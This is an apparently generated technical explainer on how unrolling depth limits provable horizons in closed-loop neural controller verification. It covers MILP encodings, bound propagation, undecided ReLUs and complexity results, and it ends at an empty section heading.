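# How unrolling depth limits the provable horizon in neural trajectory verification

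## What it means to prove something about a trajectory

Neural trajectory verification is the mathematical study of what a system can do over time while a neural network controls it. It aims for proofs that cover every starting point in a given range. Engineers want such proofs for networks that steer vehicles, balance robots or control the rate of internet traffic, because tests cover only some of the situations a controller may meet. The proofs are difficult mostly because the controller runs repeatedly and each output affects its next input, so a proof must track these effects through every step it covers.

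### A pendulum and its controller

A standard test case is the inverted pendulum, a rod with a ball on top, a hinge at the bottom, and a motor at the hinge that can push the rod back upright. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), an account of a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, includes a version of it. The system's state, the numbers that describe it at one moment, consists of the rod's angle θ from the vertical and its angular velocity ω, so it has two dimensions. A neural network, called the policy or controller, takes in these two numbers and outputs a torque u for the motor.

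Physics then turns the current state and the torque into the next state, and the rule for that is the environment update. With the competition's masses and lengths, and with time cut into slices of 0.05 seconds, the rule comes to

θ′ = θ + 0.05 ω
ω′ = ω + 0.05 (2 sin θ + 8u)

Suppose the rod leans at 1 radian and is falling slowly, with ω = 0.1, and the network outputs a torque of −0.5. The new angle is 1.005 and the new velocity is about −0.016, so the fall has just stopped. The network then takes the new angle and velocity as input, and the process repeats.

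A time step is one run of the network followed by one update of the environment, and a trajectory is the sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂, … produced by repeating it. The network and environment form a closed-loop system because each output changes the next input. Much of the research on verifying neural networks concerns the easier open-loop problem, which *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) describes as proving that a single run of the network maps permitted inputs to acceptable outputs. For the pendulum, an open-loop property might be that a rod leaning right always gets a push to the left, but proving this doesn't settle whether the rod stays up. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that a policy can be robust at every step and still end in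 an unsafe state, because errors compound over many steps.

The competition's pendulum property is a closed-loop property. For every initial state with θ between 1.0 and 1.175 and ω between 0 and 0.2, the angle θ must lie between 0 and 1 at each step from the 10th to the 20th. The initial set is a small rectangle, but it contains infinitely many points, so no finite number of simulations can test them all.

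### How a verifier settles a question about one network

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) describes a verification query as a network, a condition on its input and a condition on its output. The output condition is the negation of the property the engineer wants to prove. The verification tool searches for an input that meets both conditions. If one exists, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and the tool returns the input as a counterexample. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT), which proves the property for every permitted input. In the paper's toy example, the network's output should always exceed 5, so the output condition is that the output is 5 or less. The input (0, −1) produces 0 and is therefore a counterexample.

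The network's nonlinear part makes these queries hard. A typical network in this field alternates weighted sums, which are linear, with ReLUs. A ReLU is the function max(0, x). For negative inputs it is inactive and outputs 0, and for positive inputs it is active and outputs x. If a tool can show that a ReLU's input always stays on one side of zero, it can treat that ReLU as a linear function. If the computed bounds include both negative and positive values, the ReLU is undecided (much of the literature says "unstable"), and the tool may have to consider both the active and inactive phases.

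A small example shows how cases and bounds work together. Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, for x between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is y ≤ 1.5. Each ReLU has an output between 0 and 1, so adding their upper bounds gives y ≤ 2, which is too loose to prove the property. Splitting on the sign of x gives a tighter bound. When x ≥ 0, the second ReLU outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. When x ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so the property is proved. If the property were y ≤ 0.5 instead, the first case would contain a counterexample at x = 0.8.

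Tighter bounds would have made the split unnecessary. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2, so their sum is at most 1. These bounds are tighter than plain intervals because they preserve the dependence of both ReLUs on the same x.

Computing guaranteed limits layer by layer in this way is called bound propagation. Branch and bound splits a problem into cases and discards every case its bounds already settle. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) outlines how current verifiers combine the two. The verifier splits either the input region or the phase of an undecided ReLU, bounds each piece, and stops when every piece passes or one yields a counterexample. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always ends in one of those two ways. Graphics processors can bound many pieces in parallel.

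There are also two ways to hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. An SMT encoding (for satisfiability modulo theories) writes the network as a logical formula over linear arithmetic, in which each ReLU with input x and output y becomes an either/or:

(x > 0 and y = x) or (x ≤ 0 and y = 0)

The solver tries out combinations of phases and rules out those that lead to a contradiction. A MILP encoding (for mixed-integer linear program) replaces the either/or with a variable a that may only be 0 or 1. If L and U are a negative lower bound and a positive upper bound on x, four inequalities do the job:

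y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ U·a, y ≤ x − L·(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces y = x, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. Both encodings are exact for ReLU networks, but they may not be exact for the environment. The pendulum's update, for example, contains a sine, which isn't piecewise linear. OvertPoly, one of the MILP tools that Akinwande and colleagues tested, encloses such terms between piecewise-linear bounds. Its proofs remain valid, but an apparent counterexample may be an artefact of the bounds.

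### The k-step query

To ask about a trajectory, write f for the policy and E for the environment update, and join them into one transition function T(x) = E(x, f(x)), as Sotoudeh and Thakur did in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (2019). Let I(x) mean that x is an initial state and B(x) that x is a bad one. The k-step query is whether states x₀, x₁, …, xₖ exist such that

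I(x₀) ∧ x₁ = T(x₀) ∧ x₂ = T(x₁) ∧ … ∧ xₖ = T(xₖ₋₁) ∧ (B(x₀) ∨ B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The formula requires a start in the initial set, k transitions that each run the network once, and at least one bad state among x₀ to xₖ. If the formula is satisfiable, the values that satisfy it give a trajectory that reaches a bad state. If it is unsatisfiable, no trajectory from the initial set reaches a bad state within k steps.

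Some properties require the system to reach a goal, such as a vehicle reaching a parking spot. A violation is then a trajectory that misses the goal at every step, so the last bracket becomes a conjunction of "not in the goal" conditions, one for each step. If the environment is not fully predictable, for example because of wind or a pilot's choices, each transition gets an extra variable for the disturbance, and the proof has to hold for all its permitted values.

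This formula has no loop. T occurs k times, and since every T contains f, the formula contains k copies of the network, so the query grows with each added step. The copies share the same weights, but each has its own variables for its neurons, because a ReLU that is active at step 3 may be inactive at step 4. Writing out the loop this way is called unrolling. The result is in effect a single deep network with x₀ as its input, and a verifier built for open-loop problems can work on it.

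Conventions for counting depth can differ by one, which can matter when comparing small horizons. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) uses an otherwise similar formula, but there depth k means k runs of the network and k − 1 links between them, because the property concerns the network's outputs and the last output needs no successor state.

### The provable horizon

The provable horizon is the largest number of time steps for which a given tool proves a given property within its time and memory limits. It depends on the tool, the system and the computing budget.

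The depth of a counterexample search is different from the provable horizon. A counterexample is a single trajectory, and simulating it takes one network run per step, so a search can go a thousand steps deep with little computation. If it finds nothing, the trajectories it did not try may still contain violations. Amir and colleagues say their earlier tool, whiRL 1.0, found violations but could prove properties of practical significance only under very strong assumptions, such as that runs end within a very small number of steps. A counterexample can also limit the provable horizon. Sotoudeh and Thakur checked a pendulum controller step by step and found a violation at step 51 after about half an hour, so no tool can prove that property for that controller beyond step 50.

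A trajectory of k steps covers k·δ seconds, where δ is the length of a step, and δ varies widely between systems. Twenty steps cover 20 seconds for one of the competition's benchmarks, a cart with a rotating weight, but only 1 second for the pendulum. The double pendulum comes with two controllers, and 20 steps cover 1 second for one and 0.4 seconds for the other. Running a controller more often usually improves control, but it also means more steps, and more accumulated approximation error, over the same period. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues cite earlier results in which a higher control frequency shrank the region of states that the analysis could certify as safe.

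The bounded guarantees discussed so far cover only the first k steps. An unbounded guarantee covers runs of any length, and two old ideas from program verification can provide one. Induction checks the first k steps from the initial set, then proves that any k consecutive good steps, wherever they begin, lead to another good one. An invariant is a set of states that includes every initial state, excludes every bad state, and has no transitions leading out of it.

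Amir and colleagues used a form of induction on Aurora, a network that sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet. They proved that Aurora always eventually raises its rate when network conditions are persistently excellent. The proof needed k = 2 and took a few seconds. Proving that Aurora always eventually lowers its rate when conditions are persistently poor needed k = 5 and took about four and a half hours. Both results hold for infinite runs, so these values of k are not horizons and should not be compared with them.

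Control theorists often obtain a guarantee for unlimited time from a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure that falls at every step until the system settles. Verifying this decrease requires checking only one step, but it must hold for every state in a region. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports verification times for such conditions on six systems, including the inverted pendulum. Verification is much harder in higher dimensions. According to *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), loose bounds hinder formal verification there even with the strongest tools, and an empirical check also failed on the paper's hardest system, which has 12 dimensions.

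### Why a bare number of steps says little

The difficulty of a proof over 20 steps depends on the system. In tests by Akinwande and colleagues, OvertPoly took 1.1 seconds to compute the sets of states over 20 steps for the single pendulum, which had two state dimensions and 50 ReLUs. For a simple airplane model with 12 state dimensions and 220 ReLUs, the encoding for the same number of steps was too large for the tool to handle.

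The initial set matters as much. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, proved the competition's cart-and-pole property only after its developers shrank the initial set to 40% of its width in each dimension. In a 10-step aircraft collision benchmark, Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA proved safety for an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second and found a violation for −25.5. Those results assume the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, and the −22.5 case also fails if the pilot picks the worst one.

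Network size can also be a poor guide to verification time. The competition's navigation task has two controllers with the same architecture, and both must steer a robot around the same obstacle for 30 steps. CORA took 411.6 seconds on the controller with standard training and 2.3 seconds on the one trained for robustness.

Whether a tool finds a proof also depends on its time limit. On a 50-step benchmark with a car-like vehicle, OvertPoly took 3,941 seconds to find a proof, and a related tool, OVERTVerify, took 16,348. Akinwande and colleagues had set no time limit for OvertPoly. A one-hour limit would have stopped both tools before they finished.

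The model of the environment can change the verdict. Sasaki and colleagues list the single pendulum property as proved by CORA, whose competition version treats the physics as continuous. Akinwande and colleagues modeled the same pendulum in discrete steps of 0.05 seconds and found that the property does not hold.

A provable horizon should be reported with the network, state dimension, initial set, property, environment model and time limit used, and published figures rarely share all of these. Marzari and colleagues call the lack of standardized benchmarks for multi-step verification an open challenge. The ARCH-COMP suite, with 12 systems, comes closest to filling this gap, but each of its properties fixes the number of steps in advance. A success therefore gives only a lower bound on the tool's provable horizon, such as 20 or 50 steps.

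## How the problem grows with each added step

The size of a k-step query grows in proportion to k, but the number of undecided ReLUs is harder to predict because it depends on the bounds the verifier computes. These bounds often widen from one copy of the network to the next, so later copies tend to contain more undecided ReLUs.

### Counting variables and constraints

Take a network with r ReLUs and m outputs that controls a system with n state variables. Each step needs n variables for the new state, m for the network's outputs and 2r for the ReLUs, because every ReLU has an input and an output. The initial state needs another n, so the total for k steps is

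n + k(n + m + 2r)

The query contains kr ReLUs, and a MILP encoding needs at most one binary variable for each. If the environment update is linear, the number of constraints also grows in proportion to k, with k(n + m + r) equations for the weighted sums and state updates and up to 4kr inequalities for the ReLUs.

The competition's pendulum has n = 2, m = 1 and r = 50, so each step adds 103 variables. Twenty steps make 2,062 variables and 1,000 ReLUs.

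A nonlinear environment adds more binaries. When a MILP encloses the pendulum's sin θ between piecewise-linear bounds, it needs binaries to select the piece that applies. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025), which introduced OvertPoly, describes two ways to do this. One uses a binary for each piece. The other numbers the pieces in binary code, so ten pieces need four binaries instead of ten, but it needs more continuous variables. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) reduces products of two variables to one-variable functions with the identity xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²]. Its encoding of nonlinear systems still grows linearly with the number of steps.

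A disturbance described by d numbers at each step adds kd variables over k steps. The 50-step benchmark with a car-like vehicle has a small velocity error at each step, four state variables, two control outputs and 500 ReLUs. Unrolling it fully would require 50,304 variables for the states, outputs and ReLUs, 50 for the velocity error, and up to 25,000 binary variables for the network alone. OvertPoly reduces such encodings by leaving out the parts of each step that do not affect the state variable it is bounding.

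Recurrent networks, which carry memory from one input to the next, grow in the same way when a verifier unrolls them. According to *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020), unrolling a network with q memory units over t steps adds (t − 1)·q nodes. The paper describes unrolling as practical only for small networks and few steps.

Linear growth also depends on the encoding. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) presents an exact method in which the number of binaries can rise by about 2ʳ − 1 in the worst case for a network with r ReLUs. Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, found an exact encoding that needs only r. For a network with 12 ReLUs, that is 12 binaries instead of a worst case of about 4,095.

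Both methods describe reachable sets as hybrid zonotopes. Each point in a hybrid zonotope is a centre point plus a weighted sum of fixed directions. Some weights range from −1 to 1, others must be exactly −1 or 1, and linear equations relate the weights. With a linear environment, the encoding by Ortiz and colleagues adds kr binaries, 4kr continuous variables and k(n + 3r) equations over k steps. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023) works backward from a target to the states that lead there, and also adds r binaries per step for the network.

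Redundant equations can still make the growth quadratic instead of linear. When Ortiz and colleagues combine all the states of a k-step trajectory into one set, their equation count grows in proportion to k(k + 1)/2, because the description of each state repeats the equations of the earlier ones. For their five-step example, the formula gives 570 equations, compared with 190 for the final state alone.

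### Why a decided ReLU needs no binary

Researchers call the four MILP inequalities for a ReLU the big-M encoding because M traditionally stands for a large constant, such as the bounds L and U in y ≤ U·a and y ≤ x − L·(1 − a). Several early verifiers replaced both U and −L with a single constant M, the larger of the two. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses the separate bounds, which makes the inequalities tighter.

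If L is positive, x is always positive. Setting a = 0 would then require both y ≤ 0 and y ≥ x > 0, which is impossible, so a must be 1 and the inequalities reduce to y = x. If U is negative, setting a = 1 would require both y ≥ 0 and y ≤ x < 0, so a must be 0 and y = 0. In either case, the verifier can drop the binary variable and write one linear equation. It can do the same when either bound is exactly zero, because the active and inactive formulas agree at x = 0.

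Tjeng and colleagues could verify image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLUs mainly because they could show that a large fraction of the ReLUs never switched phase under small changes to an image. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) likewise estimates that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of which need splitting, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need splitting.

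Loose bounds also weaken the encoding of the ReLUs that remain undecided. A MILP solver usually starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Eliminating a from the two upper limits on y then gives

y ≤ U(x − L)/(U − L)

The upper bound on the ReLU is a straight line from (L, 0) to (U, U). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, it encloses a triangle with area −LU/2. The ReLU runs along two sides of this triangle, and every other point in the triangle is one the ReLU cannot produce. Doubling both L and U quadruples the area.

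In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) rank the undecided ReLUs of all layers and time steps by the area of their triangle relaxations. They assign binary variables to those with the largest areas, up to a fixed limit, and keep the triangle relaxation for the rest. Raising the limit tightens the enclosing set.

When Tjeng and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits using bounds valid for every possible image, instead of bounds for the small region they were checking, the average number of branches the solver explored rose from about 2 to about 650. An unrolled query has the same difficulty at its later copies, because the verifier has to compute their input regions.

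### How bounds widen from copy to copy

A one-dimensional system is enough to show the effect. Let the environment update be x′ = x + u, and let the controller be

u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x)

For positive x only the first ReLU is active, and for negative x only the second. Either way u = −0.5x, so the controller halves the state at every step. If x₀ lies between 1 and 2, the state stays positive forever.

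Plain interval bounds give a different picture. On [1, 2], ReLU(x) lies between 1 and 2 and ReLU(−x) is 0, so u lies between −1 and −0.5. Adding the intervals for x and u gives [0, 1.5] for x₁. The lower limit comes from pairing x₀ = 1 with u = −1, although the controller outputs −1 only when x₀ = 2. Interval arithmetic treats x and u as unrelated, so it adds their widths even though u actually cancels half of x. The next steps repeat the error on wider intervals:

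| State | Interval bounds | True reachable set | Undecided ReLUs in the copy that reads this state |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | [1, 2] | [1, 2] | 0 |
| x₁ | [0, 1.5] | [0.5, 1] | 0 |
| x₂ | [−0.75, 1.5] | [0.25, 0.5] | 2 |
| x₃ | [−1.5, 1.875] | [0.125, 0.25] | 2 |

Both ReLUs are undecided from the third copy on. The same calculation turns an interval [−p, q] around zero into [−p − 0.5q, q + 0.5p], which also surrounds zero and is 1.5 times as wide. After ten steps the computed interval is about 58 wide, while the true width is about 0.001. A ten-step encoding built on these bounds has 16 binaries, all of them unnecessary.

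Keeping the bounds as functions of x₀ removes the problem. Since x₀ is positive, the first copy has one active and one inactive ReLU, so u = −0.5x₀ exactly and x₁ = x₀ − 0.5x₀ = 0.5x₀. This lies between 0.5 and 1, so the ReLUs in the second copy are decided too, and x₂ = 0.25x₀. Repeating this gives xₖ = x₀/2ᵏ, which is positive for every k. All 2k ReLUs are therefore decided, and the k-step query becomes a linear program with no binary variables.

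### True and artificial instability

A ReLU is truly undecided if its input takes both signs over the states the system can reach. It is artificially undecided if the computed bounds cross zero but the input keeps one sign over those states. All the undecided ReLUs in the halving example were artificially undecided, and better bounds resolved them.

If the initial set is instead the interval from −1 to 2, every later reachable set also has zero in its interior, so all 2k ReLUs are truly undecided and tighter bounds can't fix their phases. Even so, the sign of x₀ determines the phase of every ReLU in every copy, so only two of the 2²ᵏ settings of the binaries correspond to real trajectories (except at x₀ = 0, where either phase is valid).

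Ortiz and colleagues found a similar pattern in a system with a position and a velocity, controlled by a network with 12 ReLUs. The starting position was between 2.5 and 3, and the starting velocity was between −0.25 and 0.25. Their encoding gives every ReLU a binary variable at each step, even if the ReLU's state is already decided, so five steps need 60 binary variables. These have more than 10¹⁸ possible settings, of which only 8 satisfied the constraints.

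Disturbances can leave a ReLU truly undecided in later copies even if its phase was fixed at the start. Suppose each step of the halving system also adds an unknown number between −0.1 and 0.1. From [1, 2], the reachable sets are then [0.4, 1.1], [0.1, 0.65] and [−0.05, 0.425], so the fourth copy and every copy after it are truly undecided. From then on, the disturbance can push the state to either side of zero at each step, whatever the earlier phases were, so the number of possible phase patterns doubles with every step. Something similar should be common in practice, because a good controller keeps the system near its target, and any ReLU that switches phase close to the target will probably stay undecided in all later copies.

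Bounds that depend on x₀ lose some accuracy once a ReLU is truly undecided, because a straight line cannot follow the ReLU's bend. With x₀ between −1 and 2, the true lower limit of x₁ is −0.5. To compute it, the verifier needs a line that stays below ReLU(−x). The line y = 0 gives only x₁ ≥ −1, while y = −x gives the exact limit. CROWN, a widely used bound propagation method, chooses between two such lines for each ReLU. Its successor α-CROWN also searches the slopes in between.

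Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, compared these methods on unrolled controllers for a linear system. A well-trained controller should bring the state back toward its set point, so the true bounds should shrink with each step. Over three steps of a four-layer network, only the exact bounds shrank. All the other methods' bounds grew exponentially with depth, and plain intervals grew fastest.

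Sosnin and Tsay then unrolled 100 wide networks and 100 deep networks over four steps. Each wide network had one layer of 60 ReLUs and each deep network had six layers of 10, so every query contained 240 ReLUs. They measured the relaxation gap, the distance between the linear program's answer and the true optimum. With interval bounds, the average gap was about 15,000% for the wide networks and 2.2 million percent for the deep ones. α-CROWN reduced these averages to 338% and 8,302%, and exact bounds reduced them to 25% and 40%. The number of ReLUs can't explain these differences because it was the same in every query.

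Exact bounds, however, are slow to compute. Each neuron requires two MILPs, one for the minimum and one for the maximum, and those for the last copies can be almost as hard to solve as the original query. For the deep networks, exact bounds took 19 minutes on average, compared with 0.03 seconds for interval bounds. Tjeng and colleagues reduce this kind of computation by starting with intervals and using a slower method only for ReLUs whose phase is still undetermined.

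### Published counts

Few papers report how many ReLUs are undecided at each step. Zhang and Xu do so for two carts connected by springs and dampers, a system with four state variables and steps of 0.1 seconds. A recurrent network with 4 memory units models the carts, and another with 8 controls them. One cart starts at a position between −1.5 and −1 and the other between 0.5 and 1, both with initial velocities between 0.25 and 0.5.

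The number of undecided ReLUs is 3 after one step, 5 after two, 6 after three and 9 after four. These appear to be running totals, since the size formula uses the same numbers to count all the binaries up to each step. The individual steps would then add 3, 2, 1 and 3. Fewer than one in five ReLUs was undecided, as four runs of the 12 memory units make 48. Zhang and Xu computed the bounds with CROWN, so some of the nine may only appear undecided because the bounds are loose. Four steps of such a small network are too few to tell whether the number per step tends to rise.

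Total binary counts are easier to obtain, but they are a poor guide to difficulty. *Reward Potentials for Planning with Learned Neural Network Transition Models* (Say, Sanner and Thiébaux, 2019) chains copies of a network in the same way for planning, where the network predicts the environment and the solver looks for the best actions. Controlling three reservoirs for 500 steps took 32 ReLUs per step, or 16,000 binaries. Steering through a small maze for 100 steps took 64 ReLUs per step, or 6,400 binaries. With the standard encoding, the solver found the best plan for the reservoirs in 33 seconds but found no plan for the maze in 6,000 seconds.

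## Why solving time can rise exponentially, and when it does not

By the usual argument, solving time grows exponentially if each time step adds undecided ReLUs, the solver has to branch on a steady share of them, and it can discard few of the resulting cases early. If each step adds u undecided ReLUs and the solver branches on a share s of them, k steps produce up to 2^(suk) cases. With ten undecided ReLUs per step and one in five needing a branch, each step multiplies the number of cases by four. Ten steps then give about a million cases, and twenty give about a trillion.

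### Testing the premises

Some steps add no undecided ReLUs. The halving system that starts between 1 and 2 is an example, as long as the verifier keeps its bounds as functions of x₀. Real controllers probably fall in between.

Solvers also don't have to branch on every undecided ReLU. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, gave binary variables to a chosen few ReLUs in an image classifier and used the triangle relaxation for the rest. Solving time stayed around 16 or 17 seconds as the number of binaries went from 3 to 9, but rose from 42 seconds with 20 binaries to 373 seconds with 29. The latter increase is exponential growth by a factor of about 1.27 per binary, much slower than doubling. Using 29 binaries achieved 88% of the tightening that all 116 candidates gave.

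Discarding cases early does the most to limit solving time. If each case splits into four at every step and the bounds eliminate three of the four on average, the number of open cases stays constant and the total number of cases grows only in proportion to k. If the bounds eliminate only two on average, the number of open cases doubles with each step.

Liao and colleagues show how much solving time can differ between networks. They ran α,β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier, on a classifier with 500 ReLUs. It verified 35% of the images with a limit of 30 seconds per image, and only 40% with a limit of 2,000 seconds. On a network with 107,496 ReLUs, it settled every image in about 2 seconds. The larger network's training had made it easy to verify but much less accurate, and it classified only 29% of images correctly.

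Smaller controllers are also not always easier to verify. Akinwande and colleagues trained controllers with half, the same and twice the standard number of neurons per layer, and both OvertPoly and OVERTVerify did best on the standard-sized one.

### What NP-completeness implies

The basic satisfiability query for ReLU networks is NP-complete, though this alone may not explain why solving time can grow exponentially. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a "yes" given the right hint. For a ReLU network, the phase of every ReLU is a sufficient hint, because fixing the phases leaves only a linear program. A query with m undecided ReLUs therefore requires solving at most 2ᵐ linear programs. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) attributes the difficulty to the ReLUs rather than the continuous input values.

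"Complete" means that a computer can quickly translate any other problem in NP into a question about a ReLU network. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer all such questions in polynomial time. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that one hidden layer and a single output are enough for hardness. A one-step query can therefore be as hard as any problem in NP, so this theorem can't explain why ten steps should take longer to verify than nine.

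Results about repeated maps come closer to the unrolling problem. *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) studies continuous piecewise-linear maps on a two-coordinate state. It constructs a map that encodes the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers A₁, …, Aₙ add up to a target B. The digits of one coordinate record which numbers to include, and the other coordinate holds a step counter and a running total. Each repetition reads one digit and adds the matching number if the digit marks it for inclusion. The initial set contains all 2ⁿ choices, so deciding whether any starting point reaches the total B solves the subset-sum problem.

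Verification can also be hard for very narrow networks. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete for deep networks with four neurons per layer and one input between 0 and 1. With one neuron per layer, verification takes only polynomial time, even when the network runs repeatedly. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) then shows that a network with four neurons per layer can simulate any computer program when run repeatedly. Deciding whether such a network reaches a target within k steps is NP-complete if k itself counts toward the size of the problem, and undecidable if there is no limit on the number of steps.

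These theorems describe the worst cases in an infinite family of problems, so they do not give a running time for a particular controller over 20 steps. The networks in the proofs are also unlike good controllers. The construction in *Iterated Narrow Networks* multiplies a coordinate by 4 whenever the simulated program moves along its tape, whereas a good controller usually brings nearby states closer together. Bournez and colleagues say their worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks. They list two open questions that matter more for practice: what happens when the network cannot increase distances, and how difficulty depends on the number of undecided ReLUs.

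### The tent map

A network with two ReLUs shows why a large number of cases need not make a proof hard. The tent map is

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2), for x between 0 and 1.

For x up to 1/2, the second ReLU outputs 0, so T(x) = 2x. Above 1/2, T(x) = 2x − 4(x − 1/2) = 2 − 2x. The graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying T twice produces two narrower tents with four linear pieces in total. Each piece covers the full range from 0 to 1 and therefore crosses the bend at 1/2, so each further application of T doubles the number of pieces, giving 2ᵏ after k applications.

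Piece counts can grow even faster with more neurons and inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives an upper bound of order n^(kd) on the number of pieces for a network with d inputs and k hidden layers of n neurons each. For the tent map, n = 2 and d = 1, so the bound is of order 2ᵏ.

The tent map's second ReLU can actually be either active or inactive in every copy, and all 2ᵏ combinations of these phases across k copies occur, each on its own interval of starting points. Splitting the initial set into smaller intervals helps little because the map doubles distances. After ten steps, an interval of length 1/1,024 can cover everything from 0 to 1.

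Yet proving that x stays in [0, 1] takes only two cases: 2x lies in [0, 1] when x is between 0 and 1/2, and 2 − 2x does when x is between 1/2 and 1. T therefore maps [0, 1] into itself, and by induction the state stays there for every k. A verifier that unrolled 30 steps and tried every combination of phases would check about a billion cases and prove the bound only for those 30 steps.

With good bounds, a verifier does not even need the two cases. If y is the second ReLU's output, the triangle relaxation gives y ≤ x/2, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x − 1/2, so 2x − 4y lies between 0 and 1. Plain intervals give [−2, 2] after one step and [−6, 4] after two, so a verifier that relied on them would still have to branch.

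The halving system that starts between −1 and 2 has two truly undecided ReLUs per step, while the tent map has one. Unlike the tent map, it has a k-fold map that is a single straight line, and it shrinks distances with every step. A one-step check proves that the state stays between −1 and 2. Neither the number of undecided ReLUs nor the number of linear pieces determines how hard a property is to prove.

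Some trained controllers allow a similar shortcut. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, looked for invariants for three recurrent controllers that balance a pole on a cart, using a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics. For a controller with two layers of 16 memory units, they proved within 12 seconds that the pole stays balanced forever. For one with a single layer of 32 units, two of the four searches timed out after 10,000 seconds. The shortcut depends on finding a suitable invariant, which can itself take a long time.

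### Time spent on bounds and time spent on solving

Sosnin and Tsay measured how much faster an unrolled query can be solved with tighter bounds. Their system has four state variables and two control inputs. The networks imitate a model predictive controller, which chooses each action by optimizing a nine-step forecast. For each of the 100 deep and 100 wide networks described earlier, they gave the MILP solver Gurobi an hour to find how far the state could move in one random direction after four steps.

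Besides interval bounds and the two CROWN methods, the experiments included bounds computed by solving optimization problems. The LP method relaxes the binary variables and solves two linear programs per neuron. Two tighter versions split each neuron's weighted sum into two or four parts and bound those separately. Another method handles only one layer at a time, and the MIP method keeps the binary variables and finds the exact bounds.

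| Bounds | Deep: bounding (s) | Deep: solving (s) | Deep: solved of 100 | Wide: bounding (s) | Wide: solving (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.03 | 996 | 76 | 0.03 | 63 |
| CROWN | 1.4 | 933 | 73 | 0.5 | 76 |
| α-CROWN | 65 | 572 | 82 | 4.0 | 50 |
| Layer by layer | 1.7 | 809 | 76 | 0.5 | 65 |
| LP | 9.4 | 423 | 86 | 3.6 | 44 |
| LP, two parts | 38 | 345 | 86 | 16 | 33 |
| LP, four parts | 85 | 272 | 96 | 36 | 30 |
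| MIP (exact) | 1,126 | 5.7 | 100 | 431 | 7.8 |

Every method solved all 100 wide networks. The average solving times cover only the queries that all methods solved, so they exclude the deep networks on which weak bounds failed.

For the deep networks, computing exact bounds took more time than it saved in solving a single query. For a single direction, the LP method with four parts had the lowest total time on deep networks, at about 357 seconds, and the plain LP method had the lowest on wide networks, at about 47 seconds.

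Because the bounds can be reused, the fastest choice depends on how many directions an engineer needs. At the average times in the table, exact bounds become the fastest choice overall from the fourth direction on for deep networks, but only from the nineteenth for wide ones. Exact bounds also give the smallest box around the reachable set, which may already be enough to prove safety.

Much of the difficulty has moved from the solving stage to the bounding stage. Computing exact bounds took 5.5 seconds for one copy of a deep network and 1,126 seconds for four copies, about 200 times as long for four times as many neurons.

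The one-copy figure comes from a separate single-step experiment, in which the solver maximized the difference between a network's action and that of the controller it imitates. Exact bounds helped much less there, cutting average solving time by 29% for deep networks and 16% for wide ones. But they took at most a few seconds to compute, so they were always worth using. Sosnin and Tsay suggest that most of the remaining difficulty came from encoding the original controller, which needs its own binary variables.

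This single-step problem was harder than the four-step one. Depending on the bounds, the solver finished only 19 to 25 of the 100 wide networks within the hour, but it had finished all 100 over four steps. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) ran a similar one-step comparison for a power converter in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*. Their solving times rose exponentially with the number of hidden layers and the number of neurons per layer. Solving times also rose when the original controller used a longer forecast, even though this added no copies of the network.

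### Measured times by number of steps

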